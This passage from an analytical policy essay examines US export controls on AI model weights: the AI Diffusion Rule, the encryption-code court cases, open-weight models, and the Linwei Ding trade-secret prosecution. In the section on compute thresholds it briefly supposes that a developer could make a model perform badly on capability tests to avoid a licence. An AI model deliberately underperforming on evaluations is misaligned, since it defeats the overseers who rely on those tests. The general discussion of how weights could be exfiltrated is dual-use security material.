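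Where a company was headquartered therefore mattered more than where it operated. An American cloud company could keep a controlled model on its own servers in Brazil, but it could not transfer the weights to a Brazilian bank without a licence that BIS expected to refuse. The bank could still use the model through an app or API, because the rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

Companies that used this exception had to meet security conditions from January 2026. They had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, in a data centre with guards or intrusion alarms and no windows in the server area. An independent assessor had to certify the site every year. Anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country could not have unescorted access.

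The companies also had to limit how fast data could leave each system that had access to the weights. If someone could extract all the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in six months at about 130 kilobytes a second, which is slow even for a home internet connection. Ordinary text answers need far less bandwidth, so a strict limit could make theft much slower without affecting most customers.

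These conditions dealt with a weakness in any export control on files. Export licensing affects only people who apply for a licence, and BIS said that thieves could instantly send stolen weights anywhere in the world.

### Models trained abroad and rented chips

The control also applied to foreign models through a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that lets the United States regulate items that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS treated a data centre as a factory and its chips as factory equipment, so if the chips were subject to the EAR, any controlled weights the data centre produced were too. According to BIS, many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made directly with American technology.

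A French company that trained a closed model in France on such chips would therefore have needed American permission to give the weights to a Polish bank. It would have needed permission even if it had done the last stage of training on other chips, because the rule also covered models that developers had fine-tuned or compressed. If the rule had not covered models trained abroad, developers could have avoided it by moving their training runs out of the United States.

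BIS separately warned companies that rent out computing power. For example, the American subsidiary of an Indian company might rent chips in Texas, train a controlled model and receive the weights there. No export has taken place, but the subsidiary may well send the weights to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a "red flag", ask whether it planned to export the model, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. Otherwise the cloud company might be guilty of aiding an illegal export. WilmerHale pointed out that this is a strict liability offence, so the government would not have to prove intent.

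The warning made sense because cloud companies charge for computing time and can estimate how much training a customer has done. They were the only outsiders likely to notice that a model was approaching 10^26 operations. But a customer could split its training among several providers, and none of them would see the total.

Foreign cloud companies faced a firmer restriction. To buy large numbers of chips under the rule's licence exception for favoured countries, they had to promise not to let companies based outside those countries rent the chips to train a controlled model.

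### How well compute measures capability

BIS applied training compute more broadly than its evidence supported. It said that performance generally rises with training compute "given a fixed model architecture", which supports comparing a larger and a smaller version of the same design. This does not establish that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is more capable than a model of a different design trained with 9 × 10^25.

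Better training methods further weaken the link between computation and ability. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to reach in 2025 would take 8 × 10^25 in 2026, and a new model with that ability would need no licence. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but it would then have covered many ordinary models trained with less efficient methods.

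Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than one per cent of the threshold.

The provision on model-generated data might have covered a closed version of Phi-4. Much of Phi-4's data came from GPT-4o, so Microsoft would have had to add the computation used to train GPT-4o to Phi-4's own. But OpenAI has not published that figure. Developers that distil a competitor's closed model usually cannot know how much computation to add, and those that do so secretly have no reason to report it.

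The threshold also did not count computation done after training. When DeepSeek's researchers had their experimental model R1-Zero answer each problem in a mathematics competition 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 71 to 86.7 per cent with the same weights. A buyer with enough chips can therefore get better results from a model than its training compute suggests, but the rule would have treated the weights the same regardless of how many chips the buyer had.

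Compute is an even worse guide to particular dangers. One of BIS's examples was a model, trained on biological sequences, that could help someone develop a weapon. By the same formula, training Evo 2, an open DNA model with 40 billion parameters, took around 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold. Evo 2 was exempt because its weights are public, but a company could have trained a more dangerous closed model of the same size and exported it without needing a licence under this entry.

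The threshold was becoming less selective as training runs grew. BIS expected leading developers to keep increasing the scale of training severalfold each year. The largest runs probably reached the threshold in 2025. If they grew fourfold a year from there, the largest run two years later would use 16 times as much computation as the threshold. Outsiders can't count exactly how many closed models exceed the threshold, because their developers rarely publish parameter and token counts.

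BIS accepted that better measures might become available and said it would consider them. The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do, but test scores arrive only after training, and a developer that wanted to avoid a licence could make its model do badly. Compute is easier to calculate and harder to fake. It would work reasonably well for deciding which models officials should examine. BIS used it for a more demanding purpose, since most applications above the threshold faced a presumption of denial. (China's 2026 draft controls use the same figure of 10^26.)

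### Objections and replies

BIS received 67 public comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Much of the criticism from industry and allies concerned the chip limits. Nvidia opposed the rule, and the European Commission complained that it treated members of the European Union differently. Only ten of the 27 members were on the favoured list, which excluded Poland and Portugal, among others, although all 27 share a single market.

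The rule's supporters replied that the alternative was less access or more theft. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and close allies, while still helping American AI to spread and giving foreign partners and companies greater clarity. BIS had found that Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in other countries to buy restricted chips, and it expected weights to be even easier to divert than chips.

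This is a good argument for requiring security wherever the weights are stored, but a weaker one for the list of countries, because a badly protected server in France is easier to steal from than a well-protected one in Poland. BIS chose the countries based on their measures against diversion and how well their companies could use AI to advance interests shared with the United States, but it did not publish an assessment of each country.

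The weights provision would probably have burdened American developers much less than the chip limits. These developers already kept the weights of their best models private and sold hosted access, which the rule did not restrict. The provision would mainly have affected companies that stored models abroad to serve foreign customers better, and they could have continued if they met the security conditions. Foreign developers had more to lose, since they would have needed the US government's permission to share some models they had trained themselves.

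The exemption for published weights made the control harder to justify. A French developer would have needed a licence to give its model to one Polish bank, but not to post it online, where anyone could download it, including the Chinese army. BIS had reasons to exempt open models, but requiring a licence only for unpublished weights gave developers that wanted to share theirs abroad an incentive to publish them, which would have defeated the purpose of the control.

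### Rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was abandoning the rule. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the department also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. These complaints were about the rule as a whole, not about whether the government should control weights.

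The announcement did not remove the text from the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury described it as a press release about a planned rescission, which left companies to decide how much risk to take. Its legal status was unclear, so in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule.

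The replacement took much longer than expected. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). That rule would have rescinded parts of the Biden framework and set up a simpler one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirmed that BIS had never enforced the rule. No company had had to calculate its training compute for a licence, and no foreign developer had tested the American claim over its weights. The November rule limited Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, but its list of new measures did not include a control on weights.

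## Encryption code in the 1990s and openly published model weights today

The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover weights that a developer had posted online, because the EAR do not apply to published technology. In the 1990s the United States made an exception for encryption code and required export licences even when the author wanted to give the code away. Some programmers found ways to avoid the requirement, and others challenged it in court. The court cases are the closest American precedents for a control on open weights.

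### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the State Department kept encryption software on the munitions list with tanks and missiles. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed it too, but American companies could export it easily only in a weakened form, typically with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by using a network of ordinary computers to try the possible values in turn. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so nobody could have used this method to find the 128-bit keys available to Americans.

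CEPA's *Curbing Code* quotes a later judgement that the controls "created a double standard that left innocent Internet users abroad less secure". The controls also hurt American companies, and there is little evidence that they achieved their purpose.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

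Officials also treated printed code differently from the same code in a file. The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption programs, but not a disk with the same programs on it. PGP's publisher took advantage of this in 1997 by printing the source code of a new version in books totaling more than 6,000 pages and exporting them legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

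### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a scientific paper, in source code and in plain English instructions, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. He wanted to share all three with other researchers, and sued after officials told him he needed a licence. A district court agreed that source code was speech.

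In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the EAR, but exporting source code still required a licence for almost every destination. Bernstein therefore continued his case against the Commerce Department.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They therefore considered the export licence requirement a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak or publish. American courts rarely accept such rules. The export rule gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants appeal to a court. The third judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making computers do things.

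The ruling was narrow. The panel stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes. The panel also expressed no opinion on compiled object code.

On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, so no court has to follow it, though lawyers can still borrow its reasoning.

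Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for his students. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled code. The district court ruled against him because it did not consider encryption code expressive enough to deserve protection.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The holding still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

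But the judges did not decide whether the licence requirement was constitutional. They accepted that what code does when it runs is relevant to how far the government may regulate it. Because the Commerce Department had just changed its rules, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether Junger could still challenge them. Camp writes in *Code as Speech* that Karn's case had gone back to a lower court after an earlier change in the law.

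Under the new rules, issued in January 2000, people could put encryption source code online without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The rules changed before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation continued until 2003, but the appeals court never returned to the constitutional question.

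The courts therefore did not end the encryption controls. Bernstein's victory probably added to the pressure on the government, along with lobbying by software companies and the code's availability abroad. But no appeals ruling still in force bars the government from requiring an export licence for encryption code.

### Source code and weights

A programmer who reads Snuffle's source code can follow how it scrambles a message, find a mistake and suggest a better method. The weights of a language model are billions of numbers with no comments, names or visible steps, and people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. Specialists can work out what some groups of weights do, but only by running the model and studying it with other software.

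Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code more than source code because they work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they classify a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint.

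Others think a model's content matters more than whether people can read it. An article in Lawfare, an online journal on law and security, argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. If courts agreed, they would apply their most demanding test, under which the government must show a compelling need and restrict no more speech than necessary. The article accepts that its claim is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It accepts that some rules on weights could be unconstitutional, but doubts that a model's answers are messages from one person to another, since its developers may disagree with those answers.

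The comparison with object code seems stronger. In *Junger*, the court protected source code because programmers communicate in it, and weights do not meet that test. The "pure speech" argument would also need some limit, because a model trained on protein sequences or road scenes is not made from anyone's speech. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and build on their work, and a court might see a ban on publishing them as a restriction on scientific exchange.

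Encryption code and model weights both perform functions when a computer runs them, and under *Junger* the government can take that into account. Encryption code hides messages, while a capable model can write software, including software for attacking other computers. The government may therefore find it easier to justify restricting model weights than encryption code.

Regulators would not face the problem of printed books again, because a model with a trillion weights would fill two billion pages at 500 numbers a page. Anyone who wants to share the model has to send a file, but that takes much less effort than scanning the printed PGP code did.

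### Licensing with safeguards

Congress or BIS can regulate model weights before any court decides whether they are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

Most of the *Bernstein* panel's objections concerned how the government ran its licensing system. It would therefore be sensible for a new system to set clear grounds for refusal, a firm deadline for decisions and a right to go to court. These safeguards would give the system a much better chance of surviving if judges later decided that weights were speech, and developers would get quicker and more predictable decisions even if judges decided otherwise.

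Ordinary export licensing lacks some of these protections. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the general law on court review of government agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims. Cremean finds that courts usually defer to the government on exports. Judges may defer less when the "export" is a public release that Americans also want to read, study or use.

Under the safeguards, officials might have to decide before they had finished testing a model, and a developer could design its model to avoid the published criteria, as companies could with the 2020 software rule. Secret criteria and open-ended reviews would avoid both problems, but the *Bernstein* panel condemned them.

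### When weights count as published

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the exemption for open weights to section 734.7(a) of the EAR. The exemption depends on whether the public can get the weights and is free to pass them on, not on how powerful the model is, who downloads it or whether the developer knows that a foreign army wants it.

A model that anyone can download, copy and pass on clearly qualifies as published, but one that a company shares only with approved researchers does not, even if there are thousands of them. Many models fall in between because their licences impose conditions. A ban on using the model for fraud probably does not disqualify it, since people may still pass on their copies, but a ban on giving copies to competitors might. BIS has not issued detailed guidance on weights.

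The exclusion covers only what the developer has published. If a company trains an open model further on its own chemistry data and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR, as is the company's unpublished training code. The rules on the activities of U.S. persons still apply.

If BIS wrote to the chemistry company to say that it needed a licence to send its model to a buyer in China, the company could post the weights on a public website instead. The buyer could then download them and, on a plain reading of the EAR, no licence would be necessary. BIS might argue that the upload was an illegal export. In the 1990s, its rules treated posting encryption software online as an export unless whoever posted it took precautions to keep foreigners out. Today's rules contain no such provision for weights.

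The EAR therefore favor open publication, the form of transfer that a government can least control, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have done the same. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online.

It is unclear how many developers would publish a model just to avoid needing an export licence. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from hosted access, and would lose much of it if customers could run the same models themselves. The incentive to publish is stronger for a company that sells chips, cloud services or technical support, since free models bring it more customers. At present, avoiding a licence gives almost every developer little reason to publish, because no entry on the Commerce Control List covers general-purpose weights and most exports of them need no licence. Any new control on closed weights would bring that incentive back.

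### Kimi K3 and the limits of an American control

The best open-weight models now come from China. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. On that estimate, the strongest open model was roughly four to six months behind the strongest publicly available closed models.

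This is a judgement by observers, not a precise measurement. A model may match its rivals at programming but trail them at something else. The judgement also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is wider.

According to CEPA, researchers at Stanford admitted in June 2024 to using Chinese open-source AI in a powerful model of their own. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to the way Huawei sold telecoms equipment. Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the products around them, so that customers come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The companies therefore have commercial reasons to keep publishing weights, and China's 2026 draft controls exempt open-source releases.

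An American ban on publishing models no better than Kimi K3 would not keep that level of ability from anyone. A user in Pakistan or Brazil would download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead. An article in Just Security likewise argues that ending American open-weight development would spread Chinese models around the world without slowing China.

A ban on publishing model weights would make a difference only for American models clearly better than every foreign open model. At present most of those are closed, and their developers do not want to publish them. If a ban did stop such a model from being published, the benefit would last only until a foreign developer caught up, perhaps a few months.

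Even a few months can be valuable. If a model could find serious faults in widely used software, its developer could spend that time helping others fix them. A six-month-old AI model may be much weaker than the latest, but foreigners who already had a strong cipher did not need a newer one, so encryption controls had no equivalent benefit.

The United States has little power over Chinese models. It could claim that a model trained on American chips was subject to its rules, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for closed weights, but Moonshot could still publish its weights from Beijing without American permission. American officials could restrict the use of Chinese models by companies in the United States, but this would not affect anyone abroad.

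### Controls that could still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only "at the right chokepoints", where someone can still withhold something.

Chips are one obvious candidate for export controls, because weights are useless without them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs two terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip, has 141 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 15 of them. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces that to four, with some loss of quality. Restricting chips can therefore limit how many people a foreign company serves with an open model, or how many AI agents an army runs at once, but it will not stop a small group that can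 rent or buy a few chips.

Export controls could also apply when the developer decides whether to publish. Until publication, one company holds the weights, and officials know whom to contact. A rule that applied at this stage would have to override the publication exclusion.

### Whether to end the exclusion for the most capable models

American officials have considered restricting open models before. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. According to CEPA, the NTIA advised against restricting exports of the models then available, but wanted the government to keep the ability to do so later. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the Trump administration opposed export controls on open weights. According to the headline of Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official*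 (2025), the United States should export such models, not ban them.

The main argument for ending the exclusion is that a release is permanent. Developers cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by further training (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an open model can only warn people, whereas it could block that ability in a hosted model the same day.

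BIS could control openly published weights with a kind of rule it already uses. Its exemption for published material has exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make guns. BIS could add a similar exception for weights and state that posting them counts as exporting them.

A public download page, however, is open to users in the United States as well as abroad. If BIS refused a licence, the developer could not publish the model in the United States either, unless it checked every user's identity and stopped users from passing on copies. An export rule would therefore in practice control what Americans may publish to other Americans, which was Bernstein's complaint. A second Just Security article argues that such identity checks and copying restrictions would destroy what makes open models useful, and favours considering each model separately. It adds that export controls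 do little about misuse within the United States.

By late July 2026, 77 organisations, including AMD, Cisco and GitHub, had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI and Google signed after the first version appeared, but Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Some of the companies involved have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, which hosted the letter, sells the chips that run them. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because free models compete with its own.

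Anthropic does not want a general ban on open-weight models. It proposes tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models* (2026). The law firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from skilled attackers. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

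Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers should have to assess and reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights.

Requiring tests before release is a better answer than ending the exclusion, at least while Chinese developers publish the strongest open models. The tests would protect people inside the United States as well as abroad. They would also remove the incentive to publish, because a developer could not escape them by giving the weights away. The case for an export control would be stronger if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of any foreign open one, and tests showed that it could help someone cause mass harm. Even then, officials could get the same delay by making release depend on the test results. Either way,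 the developer would need permission to publish, so Vagle's advice about safeguards would apply to the tests too.

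## The prosecution of Linwei Ding and the detection of illegal transfers

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Google did not discover this until the end of December 2023, although its network had logged the transfers. Any export control on private files, including model weights, depends on somebody noticing unauthorized transfers.

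### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in its data centres, so he had authorised access to the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets in those files into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The files explained how to build and run the machines that train models, but none of the categories is model weights or training data.

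Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial concerned 105 of them.

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, about a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai, which planned to make software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about his dealings with Rongshu or about Zhisuan. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

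### How Google found out

Google had guards, door badges and cameras. It limited network access for staff travelling to China and recorded transfers to outside storage. Automated tools and analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee logging in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Ding's uploads still went unnoticed, partly because of how he copied the material.

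On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. Later that month he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

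Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

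Ding's first upload went undiscovered for 19 months. Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct what he had done, but nobody had a reason to read them closely until he came under suspicion for something else. Google might never have looked if he had stopped copying in May 2023 and stayed away from the investor conference.

### The verdict and the acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret. To be guilty of theft, a defendant must intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know that this will harm the owner. Economic espionage requires the defendant to intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 years for each count of espionage.

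Ding's lawyers argued the documents were not really secret. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, and some of the information was already in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let him skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

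Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. The espionage counts failed because of timing. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the law does not require a foreign government to sponsor the theft or receive the secrets, according to Courthouse News. But Ding had to have the government in mind when he took them. The theft prosecutors presented to the jury ended in April 2023, while their evidence of his interest in the Chinese state, including an application to a government talent programme and a plan to sell services to state bodies, came from the following autumn. Prosecutors might have relied on the December 2023 download, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft.

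A US judge acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts on 20 August. In the judge's view, Ding had by late 2023 developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports it as $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing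 against the acquittal.

Other economic-espionage prosecutions have also failed. In 2024 a judge cleared the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, more than five years after the Commerce Department blacklisted it, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

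Officials can act against companies without a jury verdict. In October 2026 the State Department used a law on trade-secret theft to sanction Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

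### What an export-control charge would have required

Prosecutors did not charge Ding with breaking export controls. To do so under the 2018 Act, they would have had to prove four things:

- the files contained software or technology subject to the EAR
- sending it to China, or to a particular recipient, required a licence
- Ding exported it without one, or tried to
- he acted wilfully, meaning he knew that his conduct was unlawful

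The second point would have taken the most work. From October 2022, BIS restricted technology for developing certain advanced chips that exceeded set performance limits. Ding had started copying documents five months earlier. Prosecutors would have had to establish which chips the documents covered and whether those chips exceeded the limits. The network card and the software for managing groups of chips would have needed separate classifications.

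Proving an export would have been difficult too. An engineer in California who uploads a file to an American company's cloud service has not obviously sent it abroad. Opening the file in Shanghai or showing it to a business partner there could count as an export, but prosecutors would have needed evidence that Ding did or attempted either. If Google had needed a deemed export licence to show the files to Ding, a Chinese national, the violation would have been Google's.

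Trade-secret law avoids these problems because it covers unauthorised copying, wherever the copy goes and whether or not the information is on a control list. Prosecutors have used it even for military technology. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on systems for detecting nuclear missile launches, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

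With an export charge, prosecutors would not have needed to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, because most licence requirements for China apply to private buyers as well as the state. But export charges work better against companies such as Cadence, whose dealings with an identifiable customer leave contracts and invoices. They would seldom work at present for general-purpose model weights, which are not on the control list. Someone who stole such weights for a civilian company in China would probably face the same theft charge as Ding.

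### Who can detect a transfer

The EAR require exporters to keep records of their exports for five years, and BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Auditors can compare a company's contracts and licences with its access logs. These methods reveal mistakes, and sometimes deliberate violations by a company that must keep records. A thief produces no export records and leaves traces only in the victim's computer systems, so the government usually depends on the victim to find and report them.

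Google reported the theft, but another company might not. A laboratory that lost its best model might say nothing to avoid worrying investors and facing awkward questions from customers. Colleagues, business partners and rivals are therefore useful sources, since they may notice a second job or a suspiciously familiar product. Investigators can then use digital forensics to establish which files someone copied and when, but not to rule out other copies. Ding's signed promise of deletion shows that they cannot rely on a suspect's word for that either.

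BIS has limited means to detect illegal transfers itself. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2024 fiscal year, which had to cover both licensing and enforcement for all the items it controls. It stations about a dozen officers abroad to check that buyers are using controlled goods as promised. Their visits may reveal that a server is missing, but not that someone has made an extra copy of a file. The FBI, which investigated Ding, has far more agents, but it also depends on tips from others.

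### The size of a weights file

Model weights should be easier to guard than design documents because their files are much larger. At 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to 1.4 gigabytes. A two-terabyte file containing a model's trillion weights is about 1,400 times larger. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take four and a half hours, and a transfer of that size out of a secure system should set off an alarm. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data for this reason in May 2025.

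The large size of model weights gives less protection against an insider. Developers routinely copy weights between machines to serve customers, so a large transfer inside the network looks normal. Someone with physical access to the machines may be able to carry two terabytes out on a single portable drive. A thief can also compress the weights or send them out slowly. A limit on outgoing data also does not protect the methods used to train a model, which may fit in an email, or stop customers from copying some of the model's abilities through its answers.

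### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and attacks on suppliers. It proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
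| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

At level 5, the attacker could spend five times BIS's annual budget to steal one model. RAND thought no developer could yet defend against such an attacker while also serving customers, and that doing so would take years and government help. Ding belongs at level 3 because he had no hacking team but already had permission to read what he took.

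There is little outside evidence of how far laboratories have got. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, forecast that a fictional leading American laboratory would be at level 2 in early 2026 and working towards level 3. This was a forecast by informed outsiders. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state hackers or insiders with access to the systems that handle its weights. It therefore did not promise to stop theft by an employee in a position like Ding's who worked with weights.

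### Licences and security duties

A common objection to licensing model weights is that it stops only people who obey the law. Ding took Google's files without permission and would have been unlikely to apply to BIS for a licence. A control on weights would have let prosecutors bring another charge against someone like him, but he already risked ten years in prison for each count of theft. Licensing is most likely to deter companies, because they have assets in the United States and lawyers who read the rules.

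Supporters of controls reply that companies invest in security when the law requires them to. A developer whose model is stolen loses customers, but it is not the one harmed if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital. Without a legal requirement, the developer will probably spend less on security than the public would want. The AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions were an attempt to correct this.

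Google built its badge and logging systems without any such rule, which is some evidence for the objection. Trade-secret law gave it a reason to, because a company can lose the law's protection if it does not take reasonable steps to keep information secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken such steps. But steps that satisfy a jury in a trade-secret case may be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

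The supporters are right that security needs a legal duty, but an export licence is a poor way to impose one. The Diffusion Rule's conditions did not bind a laboratory that kept its weights in Texas, although hackers in Beijing can attack a server there as easily as one in Brazil. The European Union's AI Act is more direct: it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattacks, whether or not they export anything. American law could do the same, with level 3 as the first minimum, since developers already have some of the necessary measures in place. They could not yet meet a level 5 requirement.

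## The June 2026 US order on access to Anthropic's models

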